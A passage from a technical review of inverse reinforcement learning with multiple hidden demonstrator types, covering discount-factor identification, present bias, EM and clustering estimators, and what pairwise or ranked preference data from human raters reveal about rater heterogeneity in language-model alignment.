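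Given one expert of each kind, the extended method assigned them discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and rewarded only reaching the goal. With that reward and γ = 1, all three actions are equally good, because each eventually reaches the goal. The method therefore did not distinguish the second expert from the third, but the first expert's large margin offset this in the total.

The paper proposes two algorithms. The first finds the states where the experts' actions can be strictly better than the alternatives, then maximises the smallest margin across those states, so that a large margin for one expert cannot make up for a missing margin for another. The second, for soft-optimal experts, searches over sets of discount factors and checks whether any single reward reproduces all the policies.

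A common shortcut for soft-optimal experts is to maximise a likelihood that weights step t by γᵗ. The paper shows that this can fail when γ is unknown. Changing γ changes the weights as well as the predicted behaviour, so the true values may not maximise the weighted likelihood. The ordinary likelihood avoids this problem by weighting every step equally.

In tests with three experts in each of three simulated environments, both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience, but their estimates of the discount factors were often wrong. In the example with the two stops, the second algorithm estimated true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. In a gridworld with a cliff, it estimated 0, 0.2 and 0.52 as 0, 0.31 and 0.55. The learned rewards were more useful. When the researchers used them to plan in 100 new versions of each environment, the average loss was below 4% in every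 case except the second algorithm's reward for the example with the two stops, where it was 21%.

The delay example shows why it can be easier to recover which type is more patient than to recover the discount factors themselves. If both types share the same R and the observer sees only two-step delays, γ₁²R = 1.62 and γ₂²R = 0.72. The first discount factor must be 1.5 times the second, but they could be 0.9 and 0.6 with R = 2, or 0.75 and 0.5 with R = 2.88. A third type would not help, because it would add one equation and one more discount factor. More types help only if each adds more equations than unknowns.

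### How many experts are enough

For given discount factors, K soft-optimal experts in an environment with n states and k actions supply Knk equations. The unknowns are n rewards and Kn values of V, or (K + 1)n in all. Each new expert adds nk equations but only n unknowns, so fewer sets of discount factors can fit. Rearranging the equations shows more precisely what an expert contributes. Let Uᵢ(s) = r(s) + γᵢVᵢ(s) be the value to expert i of arriving in state s. Then

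Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) Uᵢ(s') − Vᵢ(s) = λ log πᵢ(a|s)

This equation does not contain γᵢ separately. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, the policy determines Uᵢ and Vᵢ, apart from a constant added to both. With one expert, r = Uᵢ − γᵢVᵢ gives a suitable reward for any discount factor. With two experts, both formulas must give the same reward, so

U₁(s) − U₂(s) = γ₁V₁(s) − γ₂V₂(s) + constant

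There is one such equation for each state and only three unknowns, so two experts can be enough, as long as V₁, V₂ and a constant are linearly independent. A third expert adds n equations and two unknowns, which can be used to test the assumption that everyone has the same reward.

The example with two stops does not meet these conditions, because the expert has a real choice only in the starting state. The researchers tried all pairs of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and found that every pair of different values fitted two experts exactly, each with its own reward. About 40% of these rewards led to losses of more than half in new environments. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this example and in the two gridworlds.

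This result is weaker than it looks for the example with two stops. With two experts, both discount factors remain free. The third expert adds another discount factor, but three actions in one state supply only two independent probabilities. By this count, at least one quantity remains free, so a whole curve of discount factors should fit. A search in steps of 0.01 would almost certainly miss such a curve except at the true values, which were multiples of 0.01. The evidence that three experts are enough is more convincing in the gridworlds, because they offer real choices in many states.

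### When reward and patience both differ

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* leaves open the case where each expert has a different reward as well as a different discount factor. Its approach fails in this case because each expert has a separate reward rᵢ = Uᵢ − γᵢVᵢ, and nothing connects one expert's equation to another's. Each new expert adds n new rewards, so any discount factor fits any expert, no matter how many experts there are.

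The observer must therefore learn about each type from that type's own behaviour. An exclusion restriction makes this possible because it compares the same type in two situations and does not require types to have anything in common. After separating the types' policies, the observer can solve for γ for each type.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of J known features can also help identify the discount factor. The unknowns in r = U − γV are then the J weights, the discount factor and a constant, and each state gives one equation. If there are more states than unknowns and V is not a weighted sum of the features and a constant, only one discount factor fits. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Komarova and colleagues (2018) that the form of the reward can identify the discount factor in a model like their own. The result depends on the list of features being complete, because an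 omitted feature that resembles V would look like a change in patience.

A second environment might identify the discount factor without restricting the form of the reward. If a type keeps its reward and discount factor when the transition probabilities change, the two environments give 2nk equations. The unknowns are nk rewards, 2n values and γ, and one constant is always free, so n(k − 2) equations are left over. With two actions none are left over, and several discount factors may fit. With three or more actions, most wrong discount factors should not fit. Counting equations does not prove this, and the observer still has to match the types across the environments.

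### Preferences that change over time

So far, each type has discounted the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Someone who discounts hyperbolically can change their mind simply because time passes.

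Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. After the person buys the membership, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. They distinguish three ways to deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy the membership.

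A population could therefore contain three types who have the same reward and discount functions but behave differently. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to attribute the naive type's behaviour to a different reward, such as a liking for buying memberships.

Even an observer who knows how a person discounts cannot fully recover the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated policies determine the reward only up to one free number per state, as in the exponential case. The ambiguity matters if a machine is supposed to help the person follow a consistent long-term plan. Unless the person's discount function gives the next step exactly the weight γ, for every reward there is another that predicts the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds in almost every environment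 that is guaranteed to end. Like their results for exponential discounting, this result describes the worst case.

Economists often use a simpler model of present bias, in which a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t steps later has weight bγᵗ, with b below 1. Suppose b = 0.7 and γ = 0.95. A person with these values who is offered 1 now or 1.3 one step later waits 46.6% of the time. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, they choose the later one 53.9% of the time. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because adding the same delay to both rewards only multiplies the log-odds by a positive number.

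Choices between a reward now and a reward later determine γ but only the product bR, so a strong present bias looks the same as a small R. Adding choices between two future rewards separates b from R. For sequential decisions, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) finds that exclusion restrictions usually identify both b and γ if people are sophisticated, but that they are hard to estimate precisely.

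Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020) extend this approach to a mixture in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*. Their hidden types can differ in both immediate reward and time preferences, a combination that comparing experts with a shared reward cannot handle. They give conditions under which the data determine the share of every type and the preferences of the time-consistent and sophisticated types. For naive types, and for those who only partly foresee their own behaviour, the data determine only a range of possible preferences.

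Mahajan and colleagues applied the model to households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which cost money now and prevent malaria later. About two-thirds of the sample belonged to time-inconsistent types, and both the naive and the sophisticated types were considerably present-biased. They estimate that the resulting underinvestment cost households about four times the price of a net. These figures come from a version of the model that specifies the form of the reward, so they rest on stronger assumptions than the identification results.

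## Estimating reward types from finite demonstrations

The identification results above assume unlimited data. An analyst with only a few hundred trajectories also needs a way to estimate the reward types. One of the two main methods is to cluster the trajectories by behaviour, then infer a reward for each cluster. The other is to fit the types and their rewards jointly, usually with expectation-maximisation (EM).

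Sorting demonstrators by type first lets the analyst use any single-demonstrator method afterwards, but each trajectory must be long enough to identify its type. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to choose left or right at a junction, and the analyst observes three choices per person and sorts people by the road they took more often. One cluster will have gone left 75% of the time and the other 25%. At λ = 1 and with no later consequences, the analyst would infer preferences of strength 1.10 in opposite directions, although nobody has a preference. If half the people really go left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, the clusters go left 84% and 16% of the time, and the analyst would infer a preference strength of 1.66 when the true strength is 1.39. Adding people doesn't reduce this error, because the analyst uses the same few choices to sort people and to estimate their preferences.

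Reward estimates can be poor even when the clusters are correct. The inversion formula contains log π(a|s), which is very sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. An action that a type takes 1% of the time appears about 10 times in 1,000 visits to a state, give or take 3, so its log-probability is uncertain by about 0.3. If it never appears, the estimated reward is minus infinity.

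### What a shared form of reward adds

The behaviour-first route requires the policies to be identifiable without assumptions about the rewards, and then a normalisation to recover a reward from each policy. A joint fit requires only that no other combination of shares and rewards in the assumed family produces the same data. If the family is small, this can hold even when the policies would not be identifiable without assumptions about the rewards.

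In the two rooms without a door, for example, the data can't show whether the type that goes left with probability 0.8 in room one does so with probability 0.7 or 0.3 in room two. An analyst who knows that left leads towards a window in both rooms, and that people care only about windows, can conclude that it is 0.7, because a type that likes windows must go left more often in both rooms.

Sharing the form of the reward also reduces how much data each trajectory must provide. In a grid of 36 squares with five actions, a policy has 144 free probabilities, while a reward based on four kinds of terrain has only four weights, so a choice anywhere in the grid is evidence about the same four weights.

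One choice per person can be informative if the model has enough structure. Suppose drivers choose between two roads whose lengths differ by x kilometres. For 70% of them the log-odds of taking the shorter road are x, and for the other 30%, who enjoy driving, they are −x. As x grows, the share taking the shorter road levels off at 70%. If all drivers had the same log-odds, a positive multiple of x, the share would approach 100%.

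This inference depends entirely on the assumed formula. Identical drivers who toss a coin 60% of the time, and otherwise choose like the first group, would take the shorter road as often as the mixed population at every x. Observing a second choice from each driver would distinguish the two populations.

### The EM algorithm for rewards

Babes and colleagues applied EM to this problem in 2011, using rewards that were weighted sums of hand-picked features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes a recent version, which also takes the number of types M as given. The analyst starts with guesses for the shares and rewards, then repeats four steps.

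1. *Predict.* Compute how each type would behave under its current reward. This gives Lᵢₘ, the probability that a member of type m would produce trajectory i.
2. *Assign (the E-step).* Compute the probability that trajectory i came from type m, called its responsibility: zᵢₘ = αₘLᵢₘ / Σⱼ αⱼLᵢⱼ.
3. *Update the shares.* Set αₘ to the average of zᵢₘ over all trajectories.
4. *Update the rewards (with step 3, the M-step).* Fit each type's reward to all the trajectories, counting trajectory i with weight zᵢₘ.

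For a reward with feature weights wₘ, the last step moves wₘ in the direction

Σᵢ zᵢₘ (φᵢ − Eₘ[φ])

where φᵢ is the total of each feature along trajectory i and Eₘ[φ] is the total the current reward predicts. If the trajectories that probably belong to a type cross more grass than its reward predicts, the weight on grass goes up.

In the example of drivers who go left with probability 0.8 or 0.2, suppose there are many drivers and each makes three choices. Starting from guesses of 0.6 and 0.4, EM gives the first type a responsibility of 77% for a driver who went left three times and 60% for one who went left twice. The estimated strength of preference rises from 0.41 to 0.65, 0.95 and 1.19 over three rounds, and eventually reaches the true value of 1.39. EM counts uncertain trajectories partly towards each type, so it avoids the exaggeration that comes from sorting each driver into a single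 type.

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop at a solution that isn't the best. If both guesses in the example are 0.5, every responsibility is 50% and the guesses never change. With more types, EM may merge two real groups and split a third. The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, which makes a bad answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

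This version of EM fixes the temperature at 1 for all demonstrators and does not discount later rewards. It therefore treats any difference in rationality or patience as a difference in reward. Adding temperatures and discount factors to the M-step would not solve this without the assumptions in the previous two sections.

Good predictions don't show that the estimated rewards are right. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* combines EM with a method for large, continuous state spaces and applies the combined method to 53 demonstrations by students using a tutoring program. The combined method predicted the students' decisions better than the single-reward methods it was compared with, but a wrong reward that gives the right policy would have predicted them equally well.

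### Clustering trajectories with a guarantee

Kausik and colleagues give a multi-stage algorithm that can sort trajectories or provide a good starting point for EM, and they prove when it works. In their main setting, types differ in their dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to an action.

The algorithm first cuts each trajectory into quarters and uses only the second and fourth. The gap between them makes the two quarters almost independent given the type. For each of these two quarters, the algorithm separately records how often each next state followed each state and action.

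*Subspace estimation* pools these noisy records. For each trajectory, the algorithm multiplies each next-state frequency from one quarter by each from the other, forming a table with one row and one column per next state. Averaged over all trajectories, the table is close to a weighted sum of M terms, one per type, much like the matrix whose rank gives the number of types. The average table's M leading eigenvectors give the directions in which the types' next-state distributions can lie. The algorithm discards the rest, which is mostly noise.

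The next stage computes a distance between every pair of trajectories. For each state and action that occurs often enough, the algorithm multiplies the difference between the two records in the second quarter by the difference in the fourth, and it keeps the largest product. Independent errors then cancel on average, whereas squaring a single noisy difference would give a positive distance even for two trajectories of the same type.

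The *clustering* stage links trajectories whose distance is below a threshold and looks for densely linked groups. An optional *refinement* stage then runs EM starting from those groups. Kausik and colleagues recommend softening the labels first, by assigning 80% of each trajectory's weight to its cluster and spreading the other 20% evenly over all types. Finally, the algorithm estimates each type's dynamics by counting transitions within its cluster, and uses those dynamics to label the trajectories it had set aside for the subspace stage.

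The theorem guarantees correct labels for every trajectory, with high probability, if the following quantities are large enough (leaving out constants and logarithms):

number of trajectories: M²|X| / (α_min² f³ Δ⁸)

length of each trajectory: M^(3/2) t_mix / (f³ Δ⁶)

Here |X| is the number of states and α_min is the share of the rarest type. For every pair of types, some state and action must occur with frequency at least f under both and lead to next-state distributions at least Δ apart. The mixing time t_mix is roughly the number of steps before a trajectory's state stops depending on where it started. The required length doesn't grow directly with the number of states. The paper's abstract swaps the requirements on the number and length of trajectories. Halving Δ multiplies the required number of trajectories by 256 and their length by 64, though Kausik and colleagues say these powers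 of Δ are conservative.

A test of the method used 1,000 trajectories in a grid of 64 squares. One type moved normally, while the environment tended to push the other towards the worst neighbouring square. On average, the method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starts and 50% for guessing. Clustering improved sharply once trajectories had 60 to 70 steps, nearly three times the mixing time. Across 30 random starts, EM often ended at a solution with a lower likelihood than the best one.

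The experiment measured labels, not rewards, and both types followed the same policy, so there was no difference in reward to find. The theorem can still apply to types that differ only in their rewards. It covers types that each follow their own Markov chain, as they do if the analyst works with combined states. The theorem then requires a combined state that both types visit often and after which they behave differently, and the number of trajectories needed grows with the number of combined states.

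### Clusters of behaviour and types of reward

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow the first route with neural networks, and they do measure reward recovery. Their encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, learning to produce similar lists for two slightly altered copies of the same trajectory and different lists for other trajectories. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, finds communities in the resulting network, and applies a standard IRL algorithm to each community. It doesn't require the number of types to be specified in advance.

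The main competing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, learns clusters and behaviour together, and requires the number of types and a small set of labelled trajectories as input. Mone and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated robots in five environments, with three or six trained policies in each and 100 demonstrations per policy.

For each measure separately, the table reports the better result from two versions of their method and the best from three settings of the competing method. Clustering agreement is 1 for perfect clusters and about 0 for random ones. The EPIC reward distance ignores shaping and scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

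| Environment | Clustering agreement: behaviour-first | Clustering agreement: Ess-InfoGAIL | Reward distance: behaviour-first | Reward distance: Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Walker2d | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Clustering was perfect in three environments, but the recovered rewards were still far from the true ones. In Hopper, the reward distance of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. The learned policies earned significantly more of the true reward than the rival method's policies in every environment, so the results look much better judged by imitation quality alone than by reward distance.

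Another problem appeared in Reacher, where a robot arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. The method found 12 clusters because each of the six policies sometimes bent the elbow one way and sometimes the other. The true reward depends only on the fingertip, but a reward fitted to one cluster penalised the other elbow position. When Mone and colleagues took the larger of the two rewards for each target, the distance fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

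They regard the extra clusters as useful detail about strategy, which they may be for controlling a robot. But they are a mistake for recovering reward types, since one policy produced both kinds of trajectory. Suppose a driver tosses a coin to choose between two equally good roads. Clustering her trips by route would produce two apparent types, one that always takes the first road and one that always takes the second.

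These comparisons don't show which route is better in general, because Ess-InfoGAIL is only one joint method and some of the environments were easy. In Pusher, for example, a standard clustering algorithm also separated the raw trajectories perfectly when given the correct number of clusters.

### Adding constraints that everyone obeys

Joint inference can also use what the types have in common. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* assumes that certain states are forbidden to everyone, such as squares covered by water. In each round of EM, it searches for such states among those that no demonstrator visited. Forbidding a state removes possible trajectories from the model, which makes the observed ones more likely. The algorithm repeatedly forbids the state that raises the likelihood most, until the gain falls below a threshold.

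In the main experiment, ten trajectories came from a type that likes grass and ten from a type that likes rocks. On a grid of 25 squares, the mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type. The algorithm also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because no demonstrator had visited them. The paper compares the learned and true reward weights in a chart but gives no numerical measure of the error. The learned weights were strongly positive for the terrain each type likes and negative for the terrain it avoids.

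A further test fitted one type and two types to the same mixed data, in 50 repetitions. The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.732 with one type and −203.699 with two. The paper reports that the improvement is systematic and statistically significant across repetitions. But an analyst has only one data set. With 20 trajectories, the total gain would be about 0.7, while BIC would require about 7.5 to justify four more reward weights and another share. The analyst would probably conclude that all the demonstrators want the same thing, although half seek out grass and half seek out rocks. Stopping each fit after ten rounds of EM may have reduced the gain.

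### Avoiding repeated planning

In a large environment, the first step of EM is slow. Each trial reward for each type requires solving the equations for V again. Economists developed a shortcut that uses the policy itself. If the analyst knows a type's policy and λ = 1, its value function satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) V(s')]

This equation is linear in V and r, so if the reward is a weighted sum of J features, V is a fixed part plus J parts, each multiplied by one of the weights. The analyst can compute all J + 1 parts once and then find V for any new weights by multiplying and adding.

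For a single type, this leads to a two-step method in which the analyst estimates the policy by counting choices, then finds the weights that best explain them. When types are hidden, the analyst cannot count choices by type because nobody knows which demonstrators share a type. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) therefore combined the shortcut with EM, using responsibilities in place of the missing type labels.

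Chen and colleagues develop a sequential version. Each round computes the responsibilities, updates every type's weights and share, and then updates V and the policies for the next round. They also stop calculating V after q steps each round instead of finishing. They prove that the final estimate is exactly the same for every q when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the analyst uses the equation above. This is because a solution must stay unchanged from round to round, and a partial calculation leaves V unchanged only if V is already exact.

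In their simulations of a firm that enters and leaves a market, stopping early reduced computing time by about 7–26%. In a game between several firms, it reduced computing time by about 58% when used with a more elaborate equation, which was slower than the one above but had a smaller mean squared error. In the study of cola demand, a model with ten types took 4.8 minutes on average to estimate. These speeds make it practical to try different numbers of types and many starting points.

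The method also uses the first recorded state as evidence of type. In the city of alternators and habitual commuters, seeing someone on the train on the first day raises the probability that they are an alternator from 40% to 47%. To use this evidence, Chen and colleagues assume that behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern before the record begins, which would be wrong for people who have just moved to the city.

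Faster computation can't recover types that the data don't identify. Chen and colleagues assume that the data identify the types, that the analyst knows M and γ, and that everyone has the same temperature. Their convergence proof also requires a starting point close to the truth.

### Close to non-identifiability

Types can be identifiable in principle and still be hard to estimate. Three choices per person are enough to tell population A from population B, but if A is the true population, its log-likelihood exceeds B's by an average of only 0.005 per person. B would fit the data better than A about 13% of the time with 500 people and about 1% of the time with 2,000. Many other populations between A and B fit almost as well, so the likelihood has a nearly flat ridge along which the rewards change a great deal.

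The choice of solution can also reverse an analyst's conclusion about an individual. Someone who chose option 1 twice out of three times has a 70% chance of belonging to the type that prefers option 1 under A, but an 83% chance of belonging to the type that mildly prefers option 2 under B. EM computes these probabilities, called responsibilities, as though the estimated types were exactly right, so a responsibility close to 100% measures confidence only within one solution.

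Long trajectories can make this false confidence worse. Suppose the analyst's model contains only types that go left with probability 0.8 or 0.2, but a third group of demonstrators chooses by tossing a coin. After 100 choices, the model would assign about three-quarters of the coin-tossers to one of the two types with at least 99.6% confidence, based on a small chance surplus of left or right turns.

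When types are nearly identical, estimation errors shrink unusually slowly as the sample grows. Suppose everyone chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin. The analyst sees two choices per person and fits two equally common types, which choose the first option with probabilities 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The distribution of the data depends on d only through its square, because the expected share of people who repeat their choice is 0.5 + 2d². With 1,000 people, the observed share will exceed 51.6% by chance about one time in six. The analyst would then estimate probabilities of at least 0.59 and at most 0.41, and so preferences of at least 0.36 in log-odds, in opposite directions. Halving this spurious difference would take 16 times as many people.

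Rare types are hard to estimate even when their behaviour is distinctive. Suppose 5% of people go left with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. Someone who goes left three times out of three has a 77% chance of belonging to the rare type, but someone who goes left two times out of three has only a 17% chance. An analyst who gives each person their most probable label would find about half of the rare type, and 23% of the people labelled rare would belong to the common type. Everyone labelled rare went left every time, so the policy estimated from them would imply an infinitely strong preference for left.

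Standard errors may not reveal these problems. The standard errors of Chen and colleagues assume that every type has a positive share and that the likelihood curves downwards in every direction around the true parameters. Both assumptions can fail when a model has one type too many, and when they are close to failing, the usual formulas are unreliable in samples of ordinary size. Running EM from many starting points and comparing the rewards in all the solutions with nearly equal likelihoods is more informative. The analyst can also simulate data from the fitted model, with the same number of people and choices, and check whether the method recovers the types that produced them.

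## What pairwise comparisons reveal about types of rater

The shortest demonstration is a single choice between two options, with no later consequences. Developers of language models collect such choices by asking human raters which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks response a over response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the soft-optimal policy for one step and two actions, with λ = 1.

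Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters, and the reward of a is 2 higher than that of the alternative for one group and 2 lower for the other. The first group picks a with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12, so overall half the answers favour a. The same would happen with any gap g, because σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, or if every rater were indifferent. If each rater gives one anonymous answer, no amount of data can distinguish these populations.

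Two answers from the same rater can distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. If the answers are independent given the rater's type, they agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79 in the divided population and 0.5 in the indifferent one.

### What anonymous answers determine

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a developer who wants to train one language model for everybody. Each type of rater has its own reward, and the developer wants to maximise the average over raters. One reason to use the average is that comparisons determine each type's reward only up to a constant. As with reward shaping, adding a constant to one type's reward doesn't change how models rank by average reward, but it can change which type is worst off.

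Anonymous answers don't determine the ranking by average reward either. In population B, 80% of people choose option 1 with probability 0.4 and 20% choose it with probability 0.9, so half of all answers are for option 1. Option 1's average reward is 0.12 higher than option 2's. If the two options are swapped, option 2's average reward is 0.12 higher, but half of all answers are still for option 1.

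Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous model of how rewards affect choices (Proposition 5.1). In one of their proofs, they multiply all the rewards by a large factor and add enough indifferent raters to keep the average the same. For example, if everyone prefers a by 1, 73% of answers favour a. If 1% of raters prefer a by 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but only 50.5% of answers favour a. Larger factors bring the share arbitrarily close to 50%, whichever response has the higher average reward.

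When a developer ignores rater types, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward, ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative rather than by average reward. Suppose a third of raters give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short, and the last third give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium first.

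Anonymous answers limit how well the developer can measure disagreement among raters and correct for it. Shirali and colleagues define this disagreement as the variance across raters of the reward gap between two responses. Their Proposition 5.2 shows that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous answers. M-estimators, which include maximum likelihood and least squares, choose the estimate with the lowest total penalty over the data.

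The proof assumes that the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the estimated variance depends on the prompt and the responses but not on the rater. Each answer can take only two values, so it adds one of two penalties to the total. The average penalty over raters therefore depends only on the fraction who prefer each response. Two populations with the same fractions lead to the same estimate, even if one is divided and the other indifferent. For the two camps, no method can recover the gap, whether or not it is an M-estimator, because every anonymous answer is a fair coin toss however large the gap is.

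Anonymous answers can sometimes show that raters differ, if each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. When all raters share a single reward, the log-odds of preferring c to b and of preferring b to a add up to the log-odds of preferring c to a. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, whose rewards for a, b and c are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). In the pooled answers, the first two log-odds add up to 2.424, but the third is 2.398, so no single reward fits. This discrepancy would reach two standard errors only with about 150,000 answers per pair. If two equally common types have exactly opposite rewards, there is no discrepancy, because every pair splits evenly.

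### Linking two answers

If we know which answers came from the same rater, we can estimate the variance of the gap across raters, at least approximately. Let J₁ be the probability that a rater who compares a and b twice picks a both times, and J₂ the probability that they pick a and then b. J₁ + J₂ is the overall share of answers for a, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance across raters of the probability of picking a. Shirali and colleagues divide this variance by the squared slope of σ at the average gap to get the variance of the gap.

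The last step is accurate only when preferences are weak. For two camps with gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, it gives a variance of 0.24, close to the true 0.25. For gaps of +2 and −2, it gives 2.32 instead of 4, because σ flattens as preferences get stronger.

This method doesn't require raters to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict both answers when one rater answers two different questions, then use it to predict both answers if the questions were the same. In a small simulation with three types of rater, DPO favoured a compromise over the responses it fell between, although those had higher average rewards. The variance correction reversed this.

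They also consider sending every question to one rater of each type. With M equally common types, if all M raters agree, the log-odds that they agree on a are M times the average reward gap. In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous answers. But this design requires the developer to know the raters' types, and it discards many answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method of this direct kind can converge to the best policy only if it ignores every question on which the types disagree.

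### Rankings of three responses

If raters must stay anonymous, the developer can ask each of them for more than one binary choice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that rankings of three or more responses can be enough to identify hidden types, but binary comparisons are not.

Ranking three responses can reveal the two camps even when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are (2, 0, −2) for one camp and (−2, 0, 2) for the other. Every pair then splits evenly, which a single reward could explain only if everyone were indifferent. Suppose each rater instead picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, following the soft-optimal policy both times. Indifferent raters would put b in the middle a third of the time, but these raters do so 77% of the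 time. A ranking also links several judgements by the same person without needing an identifier.

Rankings of one set of three responses aren't enough to identify many types, however. The six possible orders give five independent frequencies, while three types have eight unknowns (two reward differences for each type, and two free shares). Identifying them would also require rankings of other responses and an assumption that connects a type's rewards across questions.

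In their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit this result to other authors and describe rankings of three or more responses as necessary for identification. That claim is too strong if the number of types is known and small, since three independent answers per rater can separate two types even if each answer is binary. The claim is more plausible if preferences can have any distribution, because a fixed number of binary answers to one question then never determines the whole distribution.

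Chidambaram and colleagues also combine DPO with EM to learn the types and a policy for each. Shirali and colleagues object that EM is complex and lacks guarantees.

### How many repeats an average needs

A developer who wants only the average reward doesn't need to recover the types. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies websites such as LM Arena, where visitors compare responses from two language models and their votes determine a public ranking. One LM Arena data set contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

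In Aiyer and Shao's model, each rater's reward for each language model on each task lies between 0 and 1, and all raters share a known temperature 1/β. They assume nothing about how rewards vary between raters or tasks. The site samples combinations of rater and task at random and collects d independent answers to the same comparison for each combination. They prove that, however many raters there are, the required d grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between two language models.

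Population B and its mirror image produce the same data with two answers per rater but not with three, and Aiyer and Shao construct similar pairs for every number of answers d. If p is a rater's probability of choosing the first option, each answer is like a flip of a coin with bias p, so d answers per rater determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ across the population. The reward gap is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial, so its average can be positive in one population and negative in another that produces the same data. As d grows, polynomials approximate this function better, and the largest possible difference in the average reward gap between two such populations shrinks exponentially.

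The same function also leads to a method of estimation, because

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here pᵏ is the probability that a rater chooses the first option k times in a row, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that they choose the second k times in a row. With d answers per rater, the developer can estimate the first d terms and average them over raters. For population B, this gives 0.008 with three answers and 0.079 with ten, compared with the true average of 0.115. The estimate has the right sign with three answers but is still much too small with ten.

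For β = 1, Aiyer and Shao's bound on the missing terms implies that 18 repeats are enough when Δ = 0.01, and 31 when Δ = 0.0001. The number of sampled combinations grows much faster, in proportion to 1/Δ². A more obvious method is to fit each rater's reward gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and then average, but the number of repeats this needs grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ². Cutting off the estimates at the edge of the range biases them, and averaging over more raters doesn't remove the bias.

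Most combinations don't need the maximum number of repeats. In one version of the method, the developer draws the number of repeats at random, usually getting a small number, and gives more weight to the terms that can only be obtained from long records. In simulations with five language models and Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, this took between 1 and 2.24 answers per combination on average. Aiyer and Shao also simulated raters using scores fitted to real LM Arena votes. An unfavourable mix of tasks greatly increased the number of repeats the obvious method needed but hardly affected the other methods.

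None of this identifies the types. An analyst who asks one question repeatedly still needs 2M − 1 answers per rater to identify them. The estimated average also relies on the assumption that all raters share a temperature.

Response times may make repeats unnecessary for estimating the average preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers. Strong preferences lead to faster answers, so two opposed camps would answer sooner than indifferent raters. If all raters have the same boundary, anonymous choices and response times are enough to estimate the average preference consistently. In practice, some raters are more cautious than others, so a slow answer may reflect caution instead of a weak preference.

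### Ties hidden by a forced choice

Raters who see no difference between two responses must still pick one if the form offers no other option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask when data can separate such hidden ties from lasting differences between raters. They define three quantities for each question:

- μ is the share of answers for the first response minus the share for the second.
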